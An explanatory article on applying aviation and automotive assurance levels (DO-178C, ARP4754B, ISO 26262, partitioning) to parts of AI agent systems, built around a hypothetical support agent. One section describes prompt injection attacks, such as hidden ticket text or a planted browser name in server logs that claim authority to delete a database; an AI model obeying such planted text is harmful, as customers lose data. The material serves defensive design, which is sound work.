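# Assigning graded assurance levels to the components of AI agent systems

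## What assurance levels are and what an AI agent is made of

An assurance level is a grade given to one component of a larger system. It sets how rigorously developers must work on the component and how much evidence they must show before anyone relies on it. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A, for components whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from D, the most demanding, down to A, with a separate label, QM, for parts that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers developed both schemes for hardware and conventional software. It remains open and contested whether the schemes could also work for AI agents, in which a language model pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools.

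### Why engineers grade components

The main reason for grading is cost. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), the aircraft industry checks its flight software mostly by code review, testing and static analysis (inspecting the code without running it), with very little formal proof. These elementary methods work. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that came from a failure to verify an implementation against its safety requirements. But the methods are slow and expensive, and an airliner carries a good deal of software that nobody's life depends on, such as the software in the seat-back screens.

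A team also cannot reach the top grade by doing a little more of its everyday work. A typical target for a critical function is a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate that figure just by running the system. The evidence has to come from understanding how the system works and how people specified, built and checked it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with the ordinary ones. Few components can be developed and justified this way, so architects try to design systems in which few components need to be.

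Assigning assurance levels begins with hazards. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft that pitches down without a command. A failure occurs when a single component does not do what its role requires. Some failures create a hazard, but many do not.

Faults cause failures, and engineers sort faults into two kinds because the remedies differ. Random faults come from wear or chance in hardware, such as a cracked solder joint. Engineers can estimate their rate and fit a spare, since two units seldom wear out in the same hour. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever its trigger occurs. Every copy contains it, so a spare running the same program gives the same wrong answer at the same moment. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how the two kinds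 can combine. Designers expect that any single sensor may fail, but Bloomfield and Rushby trace the crashes to an earlier stage, at which nobody had dealt with the likelihood and hazards of one faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

Assurance levels exist chiefly because of systematic faults, whose rates can't be looked up in a table as wear rates can. For assurance purposes, a language model's tendency to produce a bad output for a given input is a systematic fault, because it comes from the trained weights and every copy of the model shares it. The fault can look random because developers usually run models with some random sampling, so the same input may produce a bad output one time in fifty.

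An assurance level applies to a component in a particular role. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers; as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it considers software as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the AI tools that aviation firms use. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, it proposes that the same tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but needs qualification to a level that matches the risk if its output is used unverified in a safety-related activity.

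A level therefore doesn't measure how capable or trustworthy a component is. A twenty-line script may need the highest level if a great deal depends on it, while a very capable model doing a harmless job doesn't need a high one. People use "level" to mean both the grade a role demands and the grade a component's evidence supports, and much of the scheme's value comes from exposing gaps between the two. A component that has never been seen to fail still falls short if nobody can produce the required evidence.

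### The parts of an agent system

Suppose a company that rents out servers and databases uses an agent to handle customer support tickets. The agent can read system logs, restart servers, send email and delete databases (customers ask for this when they close a project). Mistakes in these actions can have very different consequences. A needless restart interrupts a customer's business for some minutes, an email to the wrong person cannot be recalled, and a deleted database may be permanently lost.

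*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) documents that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition helps an engineer much in identifying what to grade. A structural definition is more useful, and NIST, the US standards institute, gives one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which an agent system has at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that supplies it with tools.

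*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source agents and describes the loop they run. In the support agent, the loop would start when a customer submits a ticket saying that their web shop has been slow since the morning. The scaffold, the conventional software around the model, combines the customer's message with the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant notes from earlier tickets. The model takes in this text and produces more text, including a request, in a fixed format, to read the shop's logs. The scaffold parses the request, runs the tool, appends the log lines to the text and calls the model again. This time the output includes a request to restart a server. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

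The model produces text, and conventional software turns some of that text into actions, so the model never acts on a server directly. Any attempt to grade the parts separately depends on this division.

| Part | What it is | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that continues the text it receives | Chooses the next step on each ticket |
| Context | The text the model reads on a given call | Standing instructions, the ticket, log lines, results of earlier steps |
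| Memory | Text that the scaffold keeps between tasks and puts into later contexts | A note that this customer's shop slows down every Monday |
| Scaffold | Conventional software that builds the context, runs the loop and carries out tool calls | The program that the company runs around the model |
| Tool gateway | The part of the scaffold through which every tool call must pass | Code that compares the owner of a database with the sender of the ticket |
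| Credentials | Keys and passwords that give the tools their powers | The key to the database service |
| Sandbox | An enclosure that limits the files, programs and network addresses within a tool's reach | A closed environment for searching logs |
| Monitors | Components, either conventional software or models, that check the agent's behaviour and raise an alarm | A second model that looks for other customers' data in outgoing email |
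| Logs | Records of what the agent read, produced and did | The trail that an engineer follows after a wrong restart |
| Human approval | A person's consent, without which certain actions cannot proceed | A support engineer who confirms each deletion |

A guard is a monitor that can block or replace an action before it takes effect. The email checker in the table becomes a guard if the scaffold holds each message until the check is complete.

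The table separates functions that a real product may combine. In many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues describe, the model's interface, the tools, the memory and the access to files all operate within a single trust domain, with no barriers between them. A product may also lack a tool gateway if some tools can act without passing through a common check.

It also matters whether a rule is written as text or as code. The company could write in the standing instructions that the agent must never delete a database unless its owner has asked. The model will usually comply, but Pirch and colleagues observe that later text in the context can override such instructions. The company could instead put the rule in the gateway, where code checks every call regardless of what the model has produced. NIST sorts safeguards into controls on the model, controls on the agent system and human oversight,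 and it lists both prompt engineering and tool restrictions under the agent system. The two should be graded very differently, because a prompt works only through the model and so can be no more dependable than the model's response to it.

### Prompt injection

The support agent reads text written by strangers, which makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, where the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. An attacker might open a ticket about a billing error and add, in white letters on a white background, that the account holder has authorised the deletion of a certain database. Someone who isn't a customer could attack through the server logs, because web servers commonly record the name that each visitor's browser reports. The attacker could visit the slow web shop with the browser's name set to a sentence addressed to the agent, which would read it when it checked the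 logs. Security specialists call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants text in this way without direct access to the AI system.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses a comparison with SQL injection to explain why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless program executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the contents of the field as a command. This works because the engine handles commands and data separately. A language model instead receives instructions, tickets and log lines as one sequence, from which it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one). Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training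 the model to give priority to its instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but David C thinks these measures may never remove the risk entirely. In the worst case, according to David C, an attacker could do as much damage as direct access to the agent's tools would allow, which for the support agent includes deleting databases.

A model's susceptibility to prompt injection is a systematic fault, and an attacker can search for inputs that trigger it. Handling ten thousand ordinary tickets without an incident is therefore weak evidence that the model will handle the next one safely if an attacker has spent a week on its wording.

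### Other scales called "levels"

Several other scales in AI use the word "level", but they grade whole models or the division of work between people and machines. None of them specifies the evidence required for a single component.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the most likely to cause confusion, partly because their meaning has changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy on catastrophic risk, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the mitigations each would require, and called the mitigations ASLs. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the term originally covered models as well, but has referred only to groups of safeguards since October 2024. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite released in February 2026, narrowed the use again. Anthropic still uses the levels to distinguish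 the protections around its existing models, but no longer uses them to prescribe controls for future ones, because it found fixed lists "overly rigid". Its summaries of the changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, issued in April and May, do not mention the levels (Anthropic, 2026). The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, and measures against theft of the model. If the support agent runs on a model with these protections, its owner cannot infer from them whether the agent will delete the wrong database.

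In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA rates each AI-based system on two scales. It first assigns an assurance level according to the safety criticality of the application, then an "AI Level" that describes who decides and who acts. At Level 1, the machine assists and the human carries out every action. At Level 2, the machine can select and carry out actions while the human keeps full oversight and can override it. At Level 3, the machine has full authority, with a human monitoring from a distance or not involved at all. The newest wording, in EASA's September 2026 conference paper, adds a Level 0 for automated handling of information that has no link to decisions. EASA published draft guidance for Level 3 in June 2026 and took comments until August. A system can easily rate low on one scale and high on the other. For example, a Level 1 display that misleads a pilot on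 final approach may be far more critical than a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance photographs overnight.

Autonomy levels for agents resemble EASA's AI Levels but have a longer history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them through the SAE levels of driving automation to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. It adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest level, observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action can have much less autonomy than an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unattended.

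Autonomy affects assurance levels indirectly. While a support engineer confirms every deletion, the tool gateway is one of two barriers against losing a database. If the company drops the confirmation, the agent moves from the approver level towards the observer level, and the gateway becomes the only barrier left. Even though its code hasn't changed, the evidence that was adequate before may no longer be enough.

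### Three views and two disputed questions

People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether to grade an agent's parts, and which. Some would reserve high levels for conventional software outside the model, such as the gateway and the sandbox, and assume that the model may produce anything. Bloomfield and Rushby lean this way when they recommend highly assured guards around components that offer only weak assurance. Others think learned components can earn levels based on evidence about the components themselves. EASA's concept of "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to training data and the training process, is an attempt to define that evidence. Still others argue that general-purpose agents cannot be graded part by part, because grading starts from a known role with known hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the eventual setting of a foundation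 model (a model meant for many applications) is typically unknown. The sharpest disagreements are over whether an agent's parts can be isolated from one another when so much of what they exchange passes through the same context, and whether a model that checks another model fails independently of it or tends to miss the same things for the same reasons.

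## How aviation and car standards assign levels

Aviation and car standards both work from the top down. Engineers start with what the vehicle does, ask how badly each function could go wrong, and then turn to the computers and programs that carry it out. In aviation, the main guide is SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), usually called ARP4754B. It covers whole aircraft and their systems, and refers to a separate standard, DO-178C, for software.

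### Failure conditions in aviation

The procedure begins with a functional hazard assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes this as a systematic examination of what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or went wrong. Engineers do it before they settle the design, because losing the brakes on a short runway has the same effect whatever mechanism drives them.

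An aircraft's brakes could fail to respond on landing, respond on one side only, or come on without a command. Each of these is a failure condition, and its severity depends on when it happens. Uncommanded braking may only jolt the passengers at taxiing speed, but it could kill everyone on board late in the take-off run, when the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway and cannot yet fly. Engineers also have to consider functions together, since the FAA warns that failure conditions that are minor or major alone can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination.

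The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets an acceptable average probability per flight hour for each. The class also determines the development assurance level of the function.

| Class | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Level of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
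| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin, or some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The strictest figure comes from accident records. Regulators estimated that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, giving each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The hundred was a round guess, so the target is only an order-of-magnitude figure, and the FAA accepts calculated results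 up to about three times higher.

With rare exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is. Designers therefore add backups and monitors, which can themselves break without anyone noticing. If a backup valve has a one in a thousand chance of being already broken on a given flight, the main valve may fail no more than about once in a million flight hours to keep the combined failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If a failure is catastrophic when the crew doesn't learn of it, the FAA requires the combination of that failure and the loss of its warning to meet the same target. Losing the warning also counts as a major failure condition by itself unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, so a component that only monitors and warns normally starts at level C.

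### What each level requires of software

Engineers next divide the function among items, which are bounded pieces of hardware or software, and assign each item a level. ARP4754B calls a function's level the functional development assurance level (FDAL) and an item's level the item development assurance level (IDAL). An item takes the level of its function unless the architecture justifies a lower one. The required level also depends on the kind of aircraft. Under EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a function that contributes to a catastrophic failure condition in a vertical take-off aircraft may need level A, B or C, depending on the aircraft's category.

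The item's level determines which objectives in DO-178C its developers must meet. An objective is a result, such as source code that complies with the detailed requirements, and developers have some freedom in how they reach it. Some objectives require independence, which here means that someone other than the author does the checking. (Independence between components is a separate matter.) The tables annexed to DO-178C give these totals:

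| Level | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| D | 26 | 2 | Traceable requirements, tests against them, control of versions |
| C | 62 | 5 | Detailed design requirements, review of source code, tests that run every statement |
| B | 69 | 18 | Tests that take every decision both ways, independent technical checks |
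| A | 71 | 30 | Tests of each condition within a decision, checks on machine code that has no counterpart in the source |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), produced in a NASA project for the FAA, reconstructs the argument behind these objectives at each level. At level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements are accurate and trace back to the system's requirements, that the finished program meets them and handles abnormal inputs, and that it works on the computer it will run on. If partitioning separates the program from others, they must also show that the partitioning holds. They otherwise have to show little about how the program works internally.

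At level C, developers must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from directly, and review the software's structure and source code against them. This work accounts for much of the increase from 26 objectives at level D to 62 at level C. Level B adds only seven objectives: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether the design and code can be verified, and one on test coverage. Its larger demand is independence, which levels D and C require only for quality assurance. At level B, a second person must also confirm thirteen technical results, including the accuracy of the algorithms.

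The coverage rules become stricter from level C to level A. For example, the support agent's tool gateway might contain the rule "delete the database if the sender owns it and an engineer has confirmed". One test, with both conditions true, runs the deletion statement and satisfies level C. Level B also needs a test in which the decision is false. At level A, developers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both true, only the ownership false, and only the confirmation false. If a programmer had left out the confirmation check, the level C test would still pass. The level B tests would also pass if the sender did not own the database in the false case, but the third level A test would expose the fault.

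Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasoning that connects the objectives to the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe. They often found none, because neither DO-178C nor its companion document explains why a given group of objectives is enough. The levels thus rest largely on experience and committee judgement. They also depend on a separate safety process to supply the right requirements. A program can meet its high-level requirements and still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong, as the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates.

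### Levels and failure rates

Level A and the figure 10⁻⁹ share a row in the table of failure conditions because severity determines both. Level A does not mean that the software fails once in a billion hours, and meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate. *Aviation Software*, by Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, explains that software faults are systematic, so engineers can identify the consequences of a failure but cannot characterise its likelihood. They therefore use the worst credible consequence to set the rigour of the work. In *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, Beland (2008), a Boeing engineer speaking for the committee revising ARP4754, listed the improper linking of probabilities to levels among the problems that the revision had to solve.

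Levels of rigour are a substitute for complete checking, which the standards still accept where it is possible. The FAA notes that engineers have traditionally found errors in simple systems through exhaustive tests and direct inspection. They turned to development assurance for systems with too many states to test. EASA exempts fully verifiable mechanical systems from development assurance, and Beland reported that the draft would let a simple item count as level A if engineers had fully tested or analysed it against the relevant failure conditions. A gateway rule with two conditions has only four combinations of inputs, so its logic could qualify. The programs that look up the owner and the confirmation would need their own evidence.

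IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, does attach numbers to its grades. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a safety function in continuous use, the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour is:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | At least 10⁻⁹ but below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | At least 10⁻⁸ but below 10⁻⁷ |
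| SIL 2 | At least 10⁻⁷ but below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | At least 10⁻⁶ but below 10⁻⁵ |

Engineers calculate the failure rates in IEC 61508 from random hardware failures. For systematic faults, which include all software faults, the standard prescribes development techniques that become stricter with the level, much as DO-178C does in aviation. "SIL 3 software" therefore means that developers used the techniques prescribed for SIL 3, not that they measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

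### The car procedure

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its levels, the ASILs, also combine rigour for systematic faults with numerical targets for hardware. The largest difference from aviation is in how engineers arrive at the level. An aviation level follows from severity, while an ASIL takes account of three ratings:

| Rating | Lowest graded class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S1 to S3) | Light or moderate injuries | Life-threatening or fatal injuries |
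| Exposure (E1 to E4) | Very rare driving situation | Situation that fills more than a tenth of driving time or arises on almost every drive |
| Controllability (C1 to C3) | At least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | Fewer than 90% could |

The standard gives the result for each combination in a table, which can be reproduced by adding the three class numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Each rating also has a zero class, for cases such as a malfunction that injures nobody, and a zero in any of them means no ASIL is needed.

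An engineer might rate unintended braking in three situations. In the first, the car brakes fully at motorway speed with traffic close behind. A rear-end collision at that speed can kill (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and neither driver has time to do much (C3). The ratings sum to 10, so the hazard needs ASIL D. In the second, a limiter restricts the false braking to a short, gentle pulse. If the engineer can defend S2 and C2 on that basis, the sum falls to 8 and the result is ASIL B. In the third, the car stops abruptly at walking pace in a car park. This situation is common (E4), but injuries would be light (S1) and the driver behind has time to stop (C1), so the result is QM.

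The safety goal "no unintended braking" takes the highest level assigned to any of its situations, which is D if the system can brake fully on a motorway. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) analysed an electronic braking system in which each wheel has both a brake and a motor that can slow it. The study also assigned D to braking too much or too little and to losing the front brakes, and C to losing only the rear brakes.

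Exposure and controllability can lower a level considerably. A malfunction that would certainly kill, but only in a very rare driving situation, gets at most ASIL A. In aviation, the same severity would normally require level A, the top grade. The car rule assumes that the malfunction and the situation coincide by chance. That assumption would fail if an attacker could wait for the worst moment to cause the malfunction.

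### How architecture lowers levels in aviation

Under the rules described so far, every component that could cause the harm carries the full level of the hazard. Both industries relax this when several components must fail together to cause the harm. The aviation rules call such a group a functional failure set. For example, if either the wheel brakes or the thrust reversers can stop an aircraft on a certain runway, the aircraft overruns only when both fail, so the two form a set.

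Beland presented the draft rules for such sets that were intended for the 2010 revision, ARP4754A. The rules allow two options when the members of a set are independent.

| Outcome if all members fail | Single member, or no independence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others at least C | Two members at B, the others at least C |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others at least D | Two members at C, the others at least D |
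| Major | C | One member at C | Two members at D |

Option 1 concentrates the effort in one highly assured member, while Option 2 spreads it over two members, neither at the top level. Under either option, a member needs a higher level if its own failure could do more harm than the minimum assumes. For example, if faulty thrust reversers could deploy in flight and bring the aircraft down, they need level A, even if their role in slowing the aircraft on the runway would allow a lower level.

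The applicant must also show that the members are independent, in one or both of two ways. Functional independence means that the members have different functions and requirements, so a mistake in one set of requirements does not affect the other. Design independence means that the hardware or software differs. For example, if two teams write different programs for a brake controller from the same specification, the programs have design independence, but both will apply any wrong speed threshold in the specification. The applicant may then lower the item levels but not the functional levels. If the brakes and reversers have separate requirements but run on the same type of computer with a common design, that computer is assigned the level for the worst outcome.

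ARP4754B, published in December 2023, kept these principles. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide by the requirements-software vendor Jama Software, the detailed method for assigning levels moved to ARP4761A, a companion standard on safety assessment. The revision also put more emphasis on unintended behaviour and required engineers to classify each element affected by a change, from "unmodified and unaffected" to "new". EUROCAE's *ED-79B* (2023), the announcement of the identical European edition, describes the revision as correcting errors and responding to specific industry comments.

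EASA's 2024 memorandum names the new edition, ARP4754B, as the standard it currently recognises, while the FAA circular that formally recognises ARP4754A has not changed since 2011. In June 2026, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), numbered AIR4757, explained points that need clarification in practice. It makes only recommendations, so it did not change the levels or the options for assigning them.

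### Decomposition in cars

The car industry's equivalent is ASIL decomposition, in which engineers replace one demanding safety requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) sets out the rules. Engineers write the level of the original safety goal in brackets after the new level, so that nobody later mistakes a B(D) component for one from an ordinary ASIL B project.

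| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

In every pair, each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Two copies of one program generally don't qualify, since they contain the same systematic faults. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the original level, a rule that *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) repeats for automated driving. Decomposition doesn't lower the targets for random hardware failures. The engineering site FS Micro explains that a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement still has to meet the ASIL D targets.

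In *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, Favaro and Piovesan (2011) work through an example that shows what the options for ASIL D involve. A processor starts an electric motor in response to a combination of sensor readings, and an undesired start is an ASIL D hazard. The hazard analysis shows that such a start is dangerous only above a certain speed, so the engineers add a speed sensor and a check that prevents activation above that speed. Adding the check does not lower any level, because it shares a processor, an operating system and memory with the main program.

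The engineers therefore move the check to a small programmable chip that has its own clock and power supply and can disable the motor's driver. The chip must meet D(D), and the main processor needs only QM(D). The chip runs no software, and Favaro and Piovesan put its price at about a tenth of a full microcontroller's. This option suits a complicated function whose dangerous outputs a simple device can recognise and stop.

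The B(D) + B(D) option would have required two comparable processors with deliberately different software, which Favaro and Piovesan call prohibitively expensive. The C(D) + A(D) option divides the effort unequally, and either part may take the higher level. ISO recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism because it is the smaller and simpler part. In one variant of the motor project, however, the engineers assigned C to the processor because they had to reuse an old safety chip that was too simple for more complex functions.

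The motor example is easy in one respect, because the motor is safe when switched off. Where switching a system off does not prevent the harm, as with steering, ISO requires engineers to show that the independent parts will remain available. Refusing a database deletion is usually safe, like switching off the motor. An agent that must restart a failed hospital server would be more like the steering, because stopping the agent would not prevent the harm.

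The 2018 second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* added both guidance on analyzing dependent failures and an annex of example architectures. ISO has listed Part 9 for revision since July 2024.

### Objections to the arithmetic

The permitted pairs make it easy to treat levels as numbers. Parker and colleagues assign 0 to QM, 1 to A, 2 to B, 3 to C and 4 to D, and treat a combination as valid if its sum is at least the hazard's value. This rule reproduces ISO's table and lets a computer search for low-cost assignments, but it does not establish that two B components together are as dependable as one D component.

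Aviation regulators raised a similar objection to the draft of ARP4754A, that if two Bs can replace an A, and two Cs can replace a B, then four Cs might replace an A. Beland called this "DALgebra" and reported the committee's reply that engineers may use the options more than once but must stay in the row for the original failure condition, so a catastrophic condition always needs at least one member at A or two at B. The committee also replied that even when two items are at level B, engineers must develop and integrate the function above them at level A. Beland added that the rule was not meant to endorse n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ.

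These replies stop the worst abuse, but neither they nor the probability targets explain why two level B items should be enough. If level C meant a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of two independent level C items both failing in the same hour would be about 10⁻¹⁰, which is better than the catastrophic target. The committee still required two level B items, which makes sense if it doubted that independence is ever complete. The option is a cautious convention, and Beland described the agreement behind it as a "delicate consensus".

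ISO 26262 is more permissive because it allows engineers to decompose a requirement repeatedly. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements and then four ASIL A requirements, the combination that aviation's row rule was written to prevent. The defence is that engineers must show independence again at every split, and that the bracketed letter, the hardware targets and the integration work all stay at the original level. This is reasonable only if the evidence of independence is good, and with four parts engineers must check six pairs for independence.

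Another difficulty practitioners raise is that components rarely contribute to only one hazard. In the braking system that Parker and colleagues studied, the rear brakes fail if both the main and the auxiliary battery fail. That hazard is rated ASIL C, so assigning ASIL A to one battery and ASIL B to the other would suffice. But losing both batteries also disables all four wheels, an ASIL D hazard for which those levels are insufficient. The six braking hazards had 11,573 minimal combinations of failures in total, many of which shared components. Parker and colleagues conclude that finding the cheapest valid assignment by hand is practically impossible.

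Their cost scale shows how much cost an automatic search can miss. It assigns 10 to A, 20 to B, 40 to C, 50 to D and 0 to QM. For a D requirement, B + B therefore has the lowest cost at 40, compared with 50 for either alternative. Favaro and Piovesan rejected the same pair as far too expensive because they included the second processor and the work of making its software truly different.

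## How the standards isolate components of different levels

Giving a component a lower level is safe only if its faults cannot spread to components with higher levels. Aviation and car standards therefore require developers to build all components that share a processor, memory or another resource to the highest level among them, unless the components have been shown to be isolated. Without that evidence, a level D maintenance log that shares a computer with a level A flight control program must meet level A.

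ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes two designs a car supplier can use. In a "maximum ASIL" design, the default, developers build everything to the highest level. This suits a controller whose software is mostly safety-related, but it makes bought-in software hard to use, because the buyer often doesn't know how the supplier developed it. In a "mixed ASIL" design, each part keeps its own level and developers add isolation between the parts. The isolation takes some processing time, and adding it can require redesigning old code whose safety functions are tightly coupled to the rest.

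### Partitioning in space and time

The autopilot, the autothrottle and other aircraft functions once each had their own computer, so isolating them took little extra work. Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for NASA and the FAA, counts as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large airliner. Integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer, reduces equipment, weight and maintenance but creates new ways for faults to spread. For example, the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost after a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

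Partitioning is meant to restore the isolation lost when programs share a computer. Rushby's "gold standard" is that a shared computer should stop faults from spreading between partitions as well as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and peripherals and dedicated lines to the others. He also gives a version that is easier to test, in which software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in other partitions does. A developer can then test a program on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and the results still hold once other programs fill them. This version needs an exception for programs that are supposed to exchange data, and Rushby left that exception for further work.

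He divides the requirement into two parts:

- **Spatial partitioning:** software in one partition cannot change another partition's code or private data, in memory or in transit, or command its private devices.
- **Temporal partitioning:** software in one partition cannot affect the service that another gets from shared resources, including their speed and the timing and length of its access to them.

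Spatial partitioning usually relies on a memory management unit, a circuit that checks every memory address a program uses against a table. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the table. Software can also enforce the partitioning, using a tool that examines the program in advance and inserts a check before each memory access it cannot prove safe. In one reported case, these checks slowed the program by only 4%.

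These inserted checks may miss an address that radiation corrupts after the check, but Rushby shows that the added risk is small. Suppose a program shares a processor with *n* others of similar size, each program has a probability *p* of suffering a flipped bit, and a flip in one program spreads to some other program with probability *x*. Each of the other programs then harms the given program with probability *px/n*, so together they raise its total risk only from *p* to *p*(1 + *x*). Rushby worries more about a flipped bit in the memory management unit, which could repeatedly send one partition's accesses into another's memory.

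For temporal partitioning, the kernel sets a timer when it hands the processor to a partition and takes control back when the time is up. The timer doesn't help if the partition has locked a shared device, because breaking the lock may leave the device in an inconsistent state. Rushby therefore gives each shared device its own partition, which serves the others under fixed rules. Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need service, take time from whichever partition is running, even if the kernel only records them for later. Under a fixed schedule, he therefore prefers programs to check for events during their own time.

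Rushby recommends partitioning even between programs that both meet level A. Showing that a program has no unintended effects is much harder than showing that it performs its intended function, and a program that briefly overwrites another program's memory may itself keep running normally.

### ARINC 653

ARINC 653 is the aviation industry's standard interface between partitioned programs and their operating system. System integrators give each partition a fixed region of memory, a place in a fixed schedule and declared communication ports.

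The schedule repeats indefinitely. Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?*, which documents an open-source implementation, calls the whole cycle a major frame and each partition's window a minor frame. In a 50-millisecond major frame, for example, flight control might get 20 milliseconds and the maintenance log 5. If the log program gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own 5 milliseconds, and flight control still starts on time. This predictability reduces performance, so Xen Project advises against using the scheduler where isolation in time is not a priority.

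Ports work in one of two modes, sampling or queuing (Lefebvre, 2026, *Towards lightweight ARINC 653 research*). A sampling port holds only the latest value, which suits an airspeed reading. A queuing port keeps messages in order, which suits a series of fault reports. A program cannot open a new channel in flight, because the kernel carries only traffic the integrators have declared.

Complying with ARINC 653 does not ensure that an operating system partitions robustly, according to a warning quoted by Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023) lists questions that the standard leaves to the implementer, including how to verify that partitions are separate in memory. The evidence of separation has to be strong because a kernel fault could expose every partition at once. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*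 (2022) therefore assigns partitioning software at least the highest level of any software it separates, which is one reason to keep kernels small.

### What a partition does not guarantee

Partitioning protects a program from design faults in programs in other partitions, but not from failure of the processor they share. Protecting against that failure requires spare processors. Partitioning also does not separate tasks within the same partition from one another.

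Partitioning also does not make the data passed through a port correct. If the airspeed program calculates 400 knots when the aircraft is flying at 140, the port delivers that dangerous value to flight control even though both partitions are working properly. Rushby requires developers to verify the receiving program on the assumption that the sender may write anything into their shared buffer at any time. The receiver can reject impossible values or compare the reading with another source. If it cannot detect a plausible but wrong value, the sender needs the assurance level that the receiver's use of the data requires. An agent's tool calls raise the same problem, because a correctly formatted request may still specify the wrong action.

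Data that was correct when sent can also become wrong by the time it is used. Rushby describes a remedy by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in which the sender attaches an expiry time to the data. Suppose engine oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5%. The sender marks each reading as valid for half a second after measurement, so the receiver doesn't need to know how fast oil temperature can change.

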